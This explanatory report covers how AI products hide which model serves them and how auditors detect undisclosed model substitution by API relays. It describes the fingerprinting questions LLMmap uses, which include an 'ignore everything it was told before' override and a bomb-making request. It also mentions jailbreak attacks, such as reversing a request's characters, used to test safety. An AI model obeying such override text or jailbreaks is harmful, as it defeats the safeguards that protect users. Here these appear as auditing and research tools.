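# Tracing Undisclosed AI Models Behind Resellers, Wrappers and Subcontracted Services

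## How a request passes from an app to a model, and who sees what

Many products sold as AI run on a model that another company built. A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a reply, and few companies train the leading ones. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI makes Kimi. These developers sell access to other firms, which build chatbots, coding tools and office assistants on the models, often without telling customers whose model they use. Between 2024 and 2026, users, researchers, regulators and the developers themselves tried in a number of cases to find out which model a service was running, or who was using a model through another company's service.

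The companies involved form a supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work; the recipient is downstream. Chipmakers are far upstream, app builders and their customers are far downstream, and cloud companies and model developers are in between. The researchers mapped about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and warn that the map has gaps because public documents omit private deals. Contracts between app companies and their model suppliers are usually private.

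### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a patient types into the chat window on a clinic's website that her knee has swollen and she would like an earlier appointment. The clinic rents the assistant from an app company and puts its own name on it, which makes the assistant a white-label product, made by one company and presented by another under its own brand. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use under its own authority. Its staff can look up the patient, read the conversation and see the app company's monthly invoice, but they know the model's name only if the app company has told them.

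The app company has no model either. Its assistant is a wrapper, a product whose main function comes from another company's model. When the patient presses "send", the app company's server adds her message to a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that she does not see (offer only free slots, keep to scheduling, sign as the clinic). The server then calls an application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to a model and gets answers back. The address that receives the request is called the endpoint. A sample in OpenAI's *Safety best practices* shows how little a request has to contain: the endpoint's address, an API key, the name of a model, the text, and an optional code for the end user. The API key is a secret string of characters that the receiving company uses to identify which account to charge, so it identifies the app company and not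 the patient.

The model name in a request refers to the model the app company ordered, but the company may have chosen that name itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, a guide to buying Claude through Microsoft's cloud, a customer can replace the standard model name with its own, which then appears in its requests.

In the example, the request goes next to a gateway, a service that offers many models through one endpoint and passes each request on. With a gateway, the app company needs only one account and can try several models without rewriting much of its software. OpenRouter, a gateway, handles the full text in transit but by default does not store prompts or replies, except for suspected child sexual abuse material and requests to certain endpoints that require retention to prevent abuse. It does log the length and timing of every request. OpenRouter notes that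 each provider behind it has its own retention policy.

The gateway gets only the patient information that the app company sends. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* describes an optional field for a stable code per end user, which OpenRouter includes in a hash (a scrambled string that can't easily be reversed) before sending anything upstream. If the app company sends no code, every patient at every clinic it serves appears upstream as the same account, and a block triggered by one abusive user can affect all of them.

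Other intermediaries disclose much less. A relay is a gateway that resells access through its own accounts without documenting where requests go. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call such services shadow APIs and exclude OpenRouter because it discloses its routing. Relays now have their own market, largely made up of users in China and other places where the American developers do not sell.

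The gateway hands the request to a cloud host, which runs the model on its own computers. One such host is Bedrock, the hosting service of Amazon's cloud division AWS. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, the developer delivers its model and AWS copies it into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to logs, prompts or replies. But under AWS's *Data retention* rules, customers who want Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must let AWS store prompts and replies for up to 30 days and review them, because the developer makes human review a condition of access. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing. AWS knows and bills the gateway as its customer.

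The company that trained the model may learn almost nothing about the request. Under Anthropic's terms for customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024), the company received usage data, such as notices of how much a customer was using, but not the content.

The table shows what each party on this route can see. It matches the general observation in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) that each party can usually see and control only the components it manages.

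| Party | Patient's identity | Text | Model's name | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Name and record | Message and reply | Only if the app company tells it | Pays the app company |
| App company | Name or account number | Everything, with its own system prompt | The name it ordered | Pays the gateway |
| Gateway | A code or nothing, unless the text contains a name | Everything, in transit | The name ordered and the host it chose | Pays the cloud host |
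| Cloud host | A code or nothing, unless the text contains a name | Everything; keeps it for some models | The model it runs | Bills the gateway |
| Model developer | Nothing | Nothing | Its own model, but not the product around it | Sees volume of use |

Whether the model's developer can see the text depends on the route the request takes. If the app company sent the request straight to OpenAI, OpenAI could keep the prompt and reply in its abuse-monitoring logs, by default for up to 30 days. If the company used a GPT model hosted by Microsoft, Microsoft would do the abuse monitoring itself and give OpenAI no access to the text. Microsoft also sells Claude, but although the customer pays through Microsoft's marketplace, Anthropic runs the service and processes the conversation. An invoice from Microsoft therefore doesn't show which company can read what the patient wrote.

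The model that answers may also be derived from another model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model, called the base model, further on new examples. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, fine-tuned its first in-house model from Moonshot's Kimi K3. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and run it on machines its developer has no access to. A lawyer who asks which model is answering could correctly be told "Harvey's model" or "a version of Kimi".

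### How the developer's rules reach the patient

Developers cannot see most end users, so they try to bind them by contract. Each publishes a usage policy with rules on who may use its models and for what. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits text to Claude, including through another company's product. The patient has signed nothing with Anthropic, so the policy applies to her through the business customer. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, that customer accepts the rules for itself and its users, is responsible for all activity under its account, and must defend Anthropic against third-party claims over its users' breaches. It also may not resell the service without Anthropic's approval.

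The same clauses reappear at the other layers. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's rule on customers and their users, so the rule also applies to buyers who go through the cloud host. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* make a gateway customer responsible for everything that happens under its keys, including use it never authorised, unless OpenRouter's own breach was the cause. OpenAI's *Service terms* require customers to make sure that their end users follow OpenAI's API documentation.

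Providers also enforce their policies through these accounts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS looks for breaches of the developers' policies as well as its own, may email questions to the account's address, and may suspend a customer that does not reply. In the clinic example, that address belongs to the gateway, whose staff do not know about the clinic. OpenAI can cut off a whole organisation when risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. It recommends, but does not require, that customers send a code for each end user so it can block one person instead.

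The clinic is the party most likely to miss a rule that applies to it. Anthropic treats setting priority on a healthcare waiting list as a high-risk use, so a qualified person must review the recommendation and the patient must be told that AI was involved. This rule probably covers an assistant that decides which patient's knee is more urgent, but not one that only moves appointments. OpenAI states that its services are not meant for diagnosis or treatment. Its *Business Terms*, since replaced by a newer agreement, also barred customers from processing protected US health information unless they had first signed a healthcare agreement. A clinic that does not know who developed the model cannot tell which of these conditions it has to meet, or whether anyone upstream has signed the agreement it needs.

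### Why companies leave the supplier unnamed

These contracts do not require the clinic's assistant to name its model. Anthropic requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but says the disclosure "does not need to identify Anthropic, Claude, or the model used".

Companies have ordinary reasons to use that freedom. The choice of model and the instructions given to it may be most of what separates one app company from its rivals. Suppliers also change. Constantin reported that OpenAI moved in September 2026 to end its contract with the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor, and that Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, cites Anthropic's decision to cut off another coding tool, Windsurf. Mensch has a commercial interest because he sells an alternative, but an app company that had promised its buyers one particular model would be in trouble if its supplier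 cut it off. Sometimes no single name would be accurate. Decagon, in the same article, sends 80% of customer queries through its own models and so leaves a fifth to others.

Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June as use of its AI agents rose. It turned positive again after Harvey launched its own model and made other changes. A seller in that position also has little wish to show buyers how much cheaper the new model is to run.

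But a downstream firm cannot examine a rented model as it could examine its own. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) shows that a firm that must explain its system's predictions has to build on explanations from the companies upstream, and that the result can get worse with each layer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds that knowledge of risks stays with individual members of the chain, most likely because of commercial confidentiality, although the law expects the user at the end to manage those risks. Researchers may also attribute a result to a named model when it came from a different one.

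The commercial reasons justify keeping a supplier's name out of advertising, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding it from a clinic that signs a confidentiality agreement, because the app company could then name its current model privately and notify the clinic whenever it switches.

### Three questions that people confuse

"Whose AI is this?" can mean three things, and the evidence for one may be useless for another.

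Which model answered is a technical question, because the app company may order one model and get another. Substitution means answering some or all requests with a model other than the one the service advertised. Neither the patient nor the clinic would notice it from an ordinary reply about Thursday's appointments.

Developers and governments care more than patients do about who the end user is. Anthropic wants to know whether a banned customer has come back through a relay, and a government may want to know whether a foreign buyer is renting computing power through a front company. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks address this by verifying a customer's identity before and during the business relationship. Even a perfect check on the app company's identity would not show which model its gateway had used.

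Who is responsible depends on law and contract. If the assistant books the patient into the wrong week and she misses treatment, proof that Claude wrote the reply would not show whether the fault lay with the model, the app company's system prompt or the clinic's calendar. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt, often without the others' knowledge, so a company that notices biased answers cannot tell whose instructions caused them. The contracts place most of the burden on the account holder, which may not know who the patient is or what caused the error. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes leaving the regulated user primarily responsible but having regulators take more account of the developers, deployers and integrators that shaped the risk.

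### The kinds of evidence

Investigators have used six kinds of evidence on these questions, and the kinds differ a good deal in strength.

- A model's own statement of its name is the easiest evidence to get and the weakest, because a system prompt can dictate the answer and a model may repeat a name from its training data.
- Leaked technical identifiers, such as a model name that a company forgot to remove from its product's traffic, can be very specific, though they may be labels that somebody made up.
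- Statistical tests include fingerprinting, which identifies a model from the way it answers chosen questions; Zhang and colleagues treat a match as support for an identification and not as proof.
- Cryptographic proofs tie an answer mathematically to a particular model or machine, but the company that runs the model has to cooperate.
- Network and payment records, such as internet addresses, shared accounts and card details, help to show who was using a model, and rarely show which model replied.
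- Documents that law or contract requires, such as filings, supplier lists and tender papers, bear most directly on responsibility, and are only as good as the honesty of the company that wrote them.

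## A 2026 audit of resellers that claim to serve GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues at the German information security centre CISPA bought answers from relays and compared them with answers from the developers' own APIs under the same model names. Their audit, released in March 2026 and since revised, was the first systematic check of whether relays deliver the models they advertise.

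### Seventeen services and their operators

The researchers looked for relays in academic work because the code that accompanies a paper often shows the address it sends requests to. They found 17 services used in 187 papers. By December 6, 2025, the most popular one had more than 5,900 citations and 58,000 GitHub stars.

The researchers then tried to identify who runs each of the 17 services, which they label A to Q, by looking for a legal name, a registration number, published terms and the recipient of payments. Only service H had a verifiable filing in China's register of website operators, and only service N appeared in an official business registry. Twelve services had published no legal documents. At 15, payments went to an individual, mostly through the payment apps Alipay and WeChat, and the operator disclosed no legal identity. These operators are not necessarily individuals, since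 a laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university runs one of the 15, service B. Four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

The researchers chose three services to test. Service A, run by an individual, ranked first for both citations and stars. Service H belongs to a registered company. Service E, also run by an individual, buys from more than 54 upstream suppliers and openly labels some of its offers as reverse-engineered, degraded, or distilled (trained on another model's answers). The researchers bought only the offers that E labelled as official, so the tests covered that service at its best. They bought eight models from each service: three of OpenAI's GPT models, three of Google's Gemini models and two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints.

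### Fingerprinting with eight questions

For fingerprinting, the researchers used LLMmap, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built for security testers who need to know which model an application runs. They named it after Nmap, a program that recognises a computer's operating system from the way it reacts to unusual network messages.

A useful question gets different answers from different models, but much the same answer from any one model whatever its system prompt. The tool uses eight questions, chosen from about 50 candidates by repeatedly adding the one that raised accuracy most. One is a request for bomb-making instructions, which models refuse in recognisably different words. Others are about the model's data cutoff date, the size of its training data, and whether climate change is a pressing issue. One is a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish. Two are about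 who made the model or what it is, and include an instruction to ignore everything it was told before. Even false replies to those two can help identify a model. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for instance, gives its name as GPT-4.

An embedding model then converts each question and each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network, trained to place replies from the same model close together and replies from different models far apart, condenses the eight question-reply pairs into a single signature of 384 numbers. Finally, the tool measures the distance between this signature and every signature in a reference database, and reports the nearest.

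Zhang and colleagues extended the list of reference models from 42 to 60, adding GPT-5 and the Gemini models, among others. They also ran the test on each developer's own API to get a baseline distance. An endpoint failed if its nearest match was a different model from the one being sold. If the name matched but the distance was more than 1.25 times the baseline, they recorded a strong deviation.

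In its developers' tests, LLMmap was right about 95% of the time when it chose among 42 models it had been trained on. Accuracy was 91% when it searched a database of signatures from those same models, and 81% for models that were added to the database but not used in training. The 81% figure is the closest to ordinary use. If a model is not in the database, the search still returns the nearest entry and so names the wrong model. Pasquini and colleagues added a check for unregistered models, which was right in about 82% of cases. Derived models are harder still to identify. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) re-ran LLMmap to name the parents of 22 derived models, and its first guess was right for 5 of them.

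A relay that knows the test questions can interfere with identification. When Pasquini and colleagues simulated a relay that intercepted two revealing kinds of reply, refusals and those naming the model or its maker, accuracy fell by more than half. It recovered when the tester switched to other kinds of question.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) addresses the narrower question of whether an endpoint's replies come from the same distribution as those of a reference. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two replies to the same prompt usually differ, but over many replies a model favours some wordings over others. The test has four steps.

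1. The tester sends the same prompts, several times each, to the reference and to the endpoint.
2. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character.
3. The tester averages these counts and computes a distance: agreement within the reference, plus agreement within the endpoint, minus twice the agreement between the two.
4. The tester mixes all the replies together, splits them at random many times and recalculates the distance for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the tester rejects the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution.

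As an invented example, suppose two replies from the official API agree at 60 positions on average, and so do two replies from the relay, but a reply from the API and a reply from the relay agree at only 45. The distance is 60 + 60 − (2 × 45) = 30. If both sets came from one model under the same conditions, all three averages would be close to 60 and the distance would be close to zero.

With about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting alterations such as compression or watermarking, so it would catch a typical alteration about three times in four. It always detected complete swaps of one model for another, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

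Gao and colleagues also used the test on 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, gave different replies from the model files Meta had released. The nine companies were established providers, and a rejection did not show that they had swapped the model. Storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory (quantization) is enough to change its replies. Two of the nine disclosed any such optimisation at the time. All of the endpoints at Together AI passed. Liang co-founded that company, and the paper discloses this interest.

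LLMmap therefore outputs a model name, which may be wrong, while Model Equality Testing detects a difference without identifying its cause. A tester can run the reference copy of an open-weight model on a private machine. GPT-5 is available only through companies that host it, so Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's own API as the reference and had to assume it was stable.

### What the 24 endpoints returned

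Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the fingerprint test, and three more matched by name but at a suspicious distance. The table gives the nearest match for each.

| Model sold | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | As sold | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | As sold |
| GPT-5-mini | As sold, but distant | As sold | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | As sold |
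| Gemini-2.5-flash | As sold, but distant | As sold | As sold |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | As sold | As sold | As sold |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older DeepSeek-V3 | As sold, but distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | As sold | DeepSeek-Chat |

Model Equality Testing ranked the three services in the same order. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 66 combinations of service, model and question set, and it rejected equality in 40 of them: 19 of 22 at service A, 14 of 22 at H and 7 of 22 at E. In 17 of 48 comparisons, the relay's response times varied more than twice as much as the developer's. This would fit a relay that switches between suppliers, but a longer route with more retries could have the same effect.

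Four of the mismatches have an obvious commercial explanation. GLM-4-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B are small open-weight models that cost little to run, so a relay that sold them as GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-Chat would keep most of the price. A buyer might not notice the substitution. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves on GPQA, a set of postgraduate-level science questions, it answered 42.93% correctly, compared with 44.61% for the real GPT-4o-mini. The gap was much wider on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

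In three mismatches, the claimed model and the identified model are both DeepSeek's. DeepSeek-Reasoner works through a problem at length before it replies and DeepSeek-Chat does not, so serving DeepSeek-Chat under the name DeepSeek-Reasoner saves computing. Accuracy on AIME also supports the match at service A, where it was 38.89 percentage points lower than the official DeepSeek-Reasoner's.

The remaining four point to a larger or newer model than the customer ordered, which cost-cutting can't explain. Service E sold Gemini-2.0-flash at $0.07 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $0.29 per million output tokens, while Google charged $0.30 and $2.50 for Gemini-2.5-flash, the model the fingerprint pointed to. Service H sold GPT-5-mini for about a fifth of OpenAI's price for GPT-5. Either seller would lose money on each request unless it got access for much less than the official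 price, which some relays can do. Service A, however, charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini-2.0-flash, so it could have supplied the newer model at a profit.

LLMmap may also have mistaken one sibling model for another, since its errors tend to fall on close relatives. This is unlikely for the Gemini pair, because in a later check the tool misidentified a genuine Gemini-2.0-flash endpoint only 2% of the time. That check did not include GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini, so the tool may have been wrong about those. A relay or one of its suppliers may also have redirected requests for an old model name to its successor without disclosing it, which would be careless but would hardly reduce the quality the buyer received.

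Even the most damaging match in the table, GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, is doubtful. Services A and E scored only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the advertised model on standard tasks, but the similarly small Qwen2.5-7B collapsed on AIME. More likely, both services sent requests to some strong model, possibly one missing from the database or GPT-5 itself with altered instructions. Model Equality Testing rejected equality for both services on both AIME and GPQA, so they did differ from OpenAI's service in some way.

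### Endpoints that passed and still gave worse answers

The largest loss of quality occurred in endpoints whose fingerprints matched the advertised model. The Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints from all three relays matched that model, although A's match was distant. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, they averaged 36.95%, while Google's own Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82%. On a set of legal reasoning questions, the relays scored 40 to 43 points lower than Google.

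Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the relays served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length, got about 73% of the same medical questions right through its official API. A lack of reasoning alone would probably not lower a capable model's score to 37%. The three relays also fell short by nearly the same margin, and each agreed with Google's API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the questions. A common upstream supplier, or one setting that all three mishandled, could explain this similarity. The researchers state that the scores alone cannot establish the cause.

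Service A's Gemini-2.5-pro shows even more clearly that a model can pass identity tests and still perform worse. Its fingerprint was exactly as far from the reference as Google's own, and Model Equality Testing found no difference on AIME, but the model's accuracy there was 40 points lower. A shorter reasoning budget, a cut-off answer or a hidden change to the prompt could lower a score without changing the style that fingerprinting measures.

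Other endpoints performed nearly as well as the official APIs. On the mathematics and science questions, service E scored an average of 2.64 points below the official APIs, compared with 6.46 for H and 9.81 for A. For GPT-5-mini on the medical questions, all three relays matched OpenAI's API more than 92% of the time.

The audit also tested safety with prompts written to trick a model into harmful answers, and a second model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 1. The relays were sometimes less safe than the official models and sometimes safer. GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 at service A under one attack, while the official model scored 0.02. Under another attack, which reverses the characters of a request, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 and the relays' versions about 0.67. Testing Gemini through a relay would therefore have made it look safer under this attack than it was.

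Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model of accuracy loss to the 24 endpoints and found no effect of the relay's price relative to the official one. Buyers still have no evidence that paying more helps. But 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a moderate effect, so the paper's conclusion that this result refutes the idea that more expensive relays are more faithful is too strong.

### How far to trust a failed test

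Nobody outside the relays knows which models they used, so the researchers built six endpoints to measure how often the tests err. Three served the advertised model. The other three served GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash as Gemini-2.0-flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner. LLMmap had a false alarm rate of 3% and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing had a false alarm rate of 4.67% and missed 18.67% of the substitutions.

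The probability that a relay which fails the test is cheating depends on how common substitution is, as well as on these rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 endpoints substitute another model. LLMmap flags 95 of those 100 and 27 of the 900 honest ones, so a failed test is right about 78% of the time (95 of 122). A pass is more reliable, because only 5 of the 878 endpoints that pass are substituting. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of substituting endpoints.

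| Share of endpoints that substitute | Chance that a failed LLMmap test is right | Chance that a Model Equality Testing rejection is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39% | 26% |
| 10% | 78% | 66% |
| 50% | 97% | 95% |

If 10% of endpoints substitute models, an endpoint that fails both tests has about a 98% chance of being one of them, assuming the tests' errors are independent. They probably aren't, because both tests rely on the text of the replies, and a relay that adds its own system prompt could fail both without substituting the model.

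False alarms cannot explain all eleven failures in the audit. With a 3% error rate, fewer than one failure would be expected if all 24 endpoints were honest. But the error rate may well be higher on the open market, where endpoints can serve unregistered models or models with unknown modifications. The researchers modelled the dishonest endpoints on mismatches that LLMmap had already reported, and every model involved was in its database. If the false-alarm rate were 10% and 10% of endpoints were substituting models, a failed test would be right only about half the time. Later work has looked for tests that are harder to fool and for proofs that do not rely on the style of an answer.

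### What the audit leaves open, and the 187 papers

Zhang and colleagues say that tests from outside cannot establish what a substituted model is, and that passing both tests does not prove an endpoint authentic. They make a stronger claim when they write that a fingerprint mismatch on a commercial offer "establishes a deceptive model claim". The evidence above supports this only if the fingerprint match is right, and it shows nothing about intent. An operator that buys from more than 54 suppliers may itself have been deceived by one of them. The three services also do not represent all 17. The researchers chose the three for popularity, availability and coverage of the three model families, and they note that the 17 may not represent the wider market.

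The audit therefore doesn't show which of the 187 papers contain wrong results. A team that used service E for GPT-5-mini probably got that model, while one that measured Gemini-2.5-flash on medical questions through any of the three relays would have published a score less than half the model's real one. The tests also date from late 2025, so they don't show what a relay served during the experiments in earlier papers, and the four services that closed can no longer be tested.

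As an illustration, the researchers assume that the experiments in 30% of the papers, about 56, would have to be repeated, and estimate the cost at $115,000 to $140,000 in fees and working time. That is a small sum for so many papers, and it excludes later work that relied on their results. The cost would fall on authors who believed they were testing a named model, most of whom wrote when no norm required anyone to verify an endpoint.

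Zhang and colleagues kept the papers' titles and authors confidential and have been notifying the authors, some of whom have acknowledged receipt. They also reported the substitutions to the developers, who have partly acknowledged them. They did not contact the relays, because a warning might have changed the behaviour under study, and they masked the relays' names in print.

For researchers who cannot get official access, the audit recommends fingerprinting an endpoint with at least 24 questions, then running Model Equality Testing and three separate sessions on a benchmark. It also recommends checking that a registered legal entity is behind the service. Because relays can change suppliers at any time, it advises repeating a few of the fingerprint questions daily or every few thousand requests, and publishing the endpoint's address, the access dates and the raw replies with the paper.

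## Tests and proofs of which model answered

The CISPA researchers measured their tests' error rates on endpoints that served either the advertised model every time or a substitute every time. A seller can also substitute on only some requests, and an honest host can run the right model with settings that change its answers. Several research groups have designed tests for these harder cases, and others have tried to replace testing with cryptographic proof.

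### Substituting on one request in ten

A seller can save money by sending a tenth of all requests to a cheaper model, which researchers call partial substitution. A customer is unlikely to notice this from a single reply. In a sample of 200 replies, about 20 would come from the substitute.

Model Equality Testing detects partial substitution poorly, as the invented example from the previous section shows. With full substitution, replies agreed at 60 positions within each source and 45 between the two, giving a distance of 30. If the relay substitutes on only 10% of requests, two of its replies agree at 57.3 positions on average, and one of its replies agrees with an official one at 58.5. The distance is then 60 + 57.3 − (2 × 58.5) = 0.3, a hundredth of its earlier value, because it shrinks with the square of the substituted share.

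A test needs far fewer requests if the substitute sometimes writes something that the claimed model almost never would. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) calls such a reply a tell. Suppose a share ε of requests goes to the substitute and a share q of the substitute's replies are tells. The chance of seeing at least one tell in m requests is then 1 − (1 − εq)^m. If ε is 10% and q is 50%, about 60 requests give a 95% chance. Halving the substituted share doubles the number of requests needed when there are tells, compared with quadrupling it when there are none.

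### Why honest hosts differ

Many companies host the same open-weight models, and each chooses its own settings. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word, cut-offs exclude the least likely words, and penalties reduce repetition. A host may also add a default system prompt, store the model's numbers at lower precision or use different software to run it. Most hosts document few of these choices.

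Small formatting differences can distort a test's result. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the Model Equality Testing statistic on Mistral-7B as served by Hugging Face, and the test rejected the endpoint every time. The service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

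Other differences have legitimate causes. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies that hosted the same open-weight model and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs, because the companies used different precision and software. A buyer who treated every such difference as fraud would wrongly accuse most of these companies.

These differences also affect how far to trust the CISPA audit. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) re-ran LLMmap on 16 endpoints that served the claimed model, and it flagged five (31%), whereas the CISPA team had measured a false alarm rate of 3%. When Fang and colleagues added role instructions, reference documents or a different temperature, as ordinary products do, LLMmap flagged 19 of 30 set-ups that served the claimed model, and Model Equality Testing flagged 29. If a tenth of endpoints on the open market were substituting, about 25% of those LLMmap flagged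 would actually be substituting at a 31% false alarm rate, compared with 78% at a 3% rate. Fang and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method on a small sample, so 31% should not simply replace 3%. But a relay that serves the claimed model and adds its own system prompt is much more likely to fail than the CISPA figures suggest.

A fair test therefore has to compare an endpoint with the whole range of honest ways to run the model. This reduces false alarms but makes dishonest sellers harder to catch.

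### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that separates differences caused by an honest host's settings from those caused by partial substitution. An honest host's settings shift all its replies in roughly the same direction, while partial substitution adds a few replies that are improbable under the claimed model at any temperature. The test cancels the common shift, then counts the replies that are still improbable. The auditor must be able to run the claimed model, so the test works only for open-weight models.

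1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts to the endpoint, once each. The prompts come from real user conversations, programming and mathematics, in English and Chinese.
2. The auditor runs the claimed model over each reply and records how probable the model rated every token the endpoint chose. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal.
3. For each reply, the auditor adds up the surprisals, subtracts the total expected of the claimed model's own writing, and divides by the standard deviation. In symbols, z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ², where s is a token's surprisal, H its expected value and σ² its variance.
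4. The auditor recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero.
5. The auditor counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose a reply has 100 places where the claimed model chooses between two words and picks the less likely one 10% of the time. A reply from that model contains about 10 unlikely words, with a standard deviation of 3, so a reply with 30 scores (30 − 10) / 3 = 6.7. Now suppose an honest host runs the model at a higher temperature, at which the model picks the unlikely word 15% of the time. A typical reply from that host scores 1.7. Once the auditor raises the temperature in the calculation to match, the typical reply scores zero, while the reply with 30 unlikely words still scores 4.2.

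To decide how many atypical replies are too many, the auditor generates replies from the claimed model under 16 to 19 honest configurations, which vary the temperature, cut-offs, penalties, system prompt and precision. For each configuration, the auditor finds the number of atypical replies that 95% of honest audits do not exceed, then uses the largest of these numbers as the threshold. The threshold was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200, depending on the model and type of request.

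Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints that independent companies offered through OpenRouter, 17 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. They requested short replies with fixed settings, and replies of up to 400 tokens with each host's default settings. No endpoint had a false alarm rate above 0.069, and 23 of the 26 stayed below 0.01 for both types of request.

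The test's power (its chance of catching a substitution) was measured by mixing real replies from six cheaper or older models into replies from the claimed model. Each setting combined one claimed model, one substitute and one type of request. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings, and the median was 0.99. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

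The three weak settings all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the release before the claimed model. On short replies, the test's power was 0.33 and 0.42, and doubling the number of requests raised it to 0.62 and 0.71. On longer replies, the test almost never caught the old model when it came from the developer's own platform, even at 25% substitution. It caught the same model from another host 69% of the time at 10% substitution, so something in how the two hosts run the model must affect detection. The failure is less serious for buyers because a model of the same size costs about as much to run, so a seller would gain little from the swap.

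A more serious limitation is that the false alarm figure covers only hosts that follow the requested temperature, do not document a system prompt of their own and do not compress the model to 4-bit precision. Mei and colleagues set aside ten endpoints that broke at least one of these conditions. On longer replies, the test flagged six of the ten in more than 10% of audits, and it flagged one host, which openly adds a system prompt, in 99% of audits. A buyer therefore has to read the host's documentation before treating a flag as evidence of substitution.

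The model developer's own endpoint was also hard to classify. In an earlier study, the team found that this endpoint discourages repetition with a penalty of about 1.5. When they removed penalties from the list of honest configurations, the test flagged it in 27% of audits with short replies. An auditor who treats the downloadable model as the only genuine version could therefore wrongly accuse the developer of not serving the genuine model.

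Mei and colleagues also calibrated Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues on the same honest configurations. At 10% substitution on short replies, neither test detected anything. Mei's team used its own adaptations of both tests, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic above, because both test for a shift across the whole batch.

### Four tests with different requirements

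The rank-based uniformity test also needs the claimed model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Zhu and colleagues send 100 ordinary prompts to an endpoint, once each, and generate 100 replies to each prompt on their own machine. They score every reply by how unlikely its words are and rank the endpoint's reply among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so ranks clustered at one end mean the models differ.

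The test reliably detected complete replacement by a different model and hidden instructions that remove safety limits. It could not reliably detect Gemma or Mistral models compressed to 8-bit precision, and neither could the two methods it was compared with. It found clear differences in Llama-3.2-3B on commercial endpoints at two hosts, Nebius and Novita. It has not been tested against a seller who knows the method.

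For closed models such as GPT and Claude, an auditor has to compare the seller with an official endpoint, as the CISPA team did. The other three methods also use this comparison.

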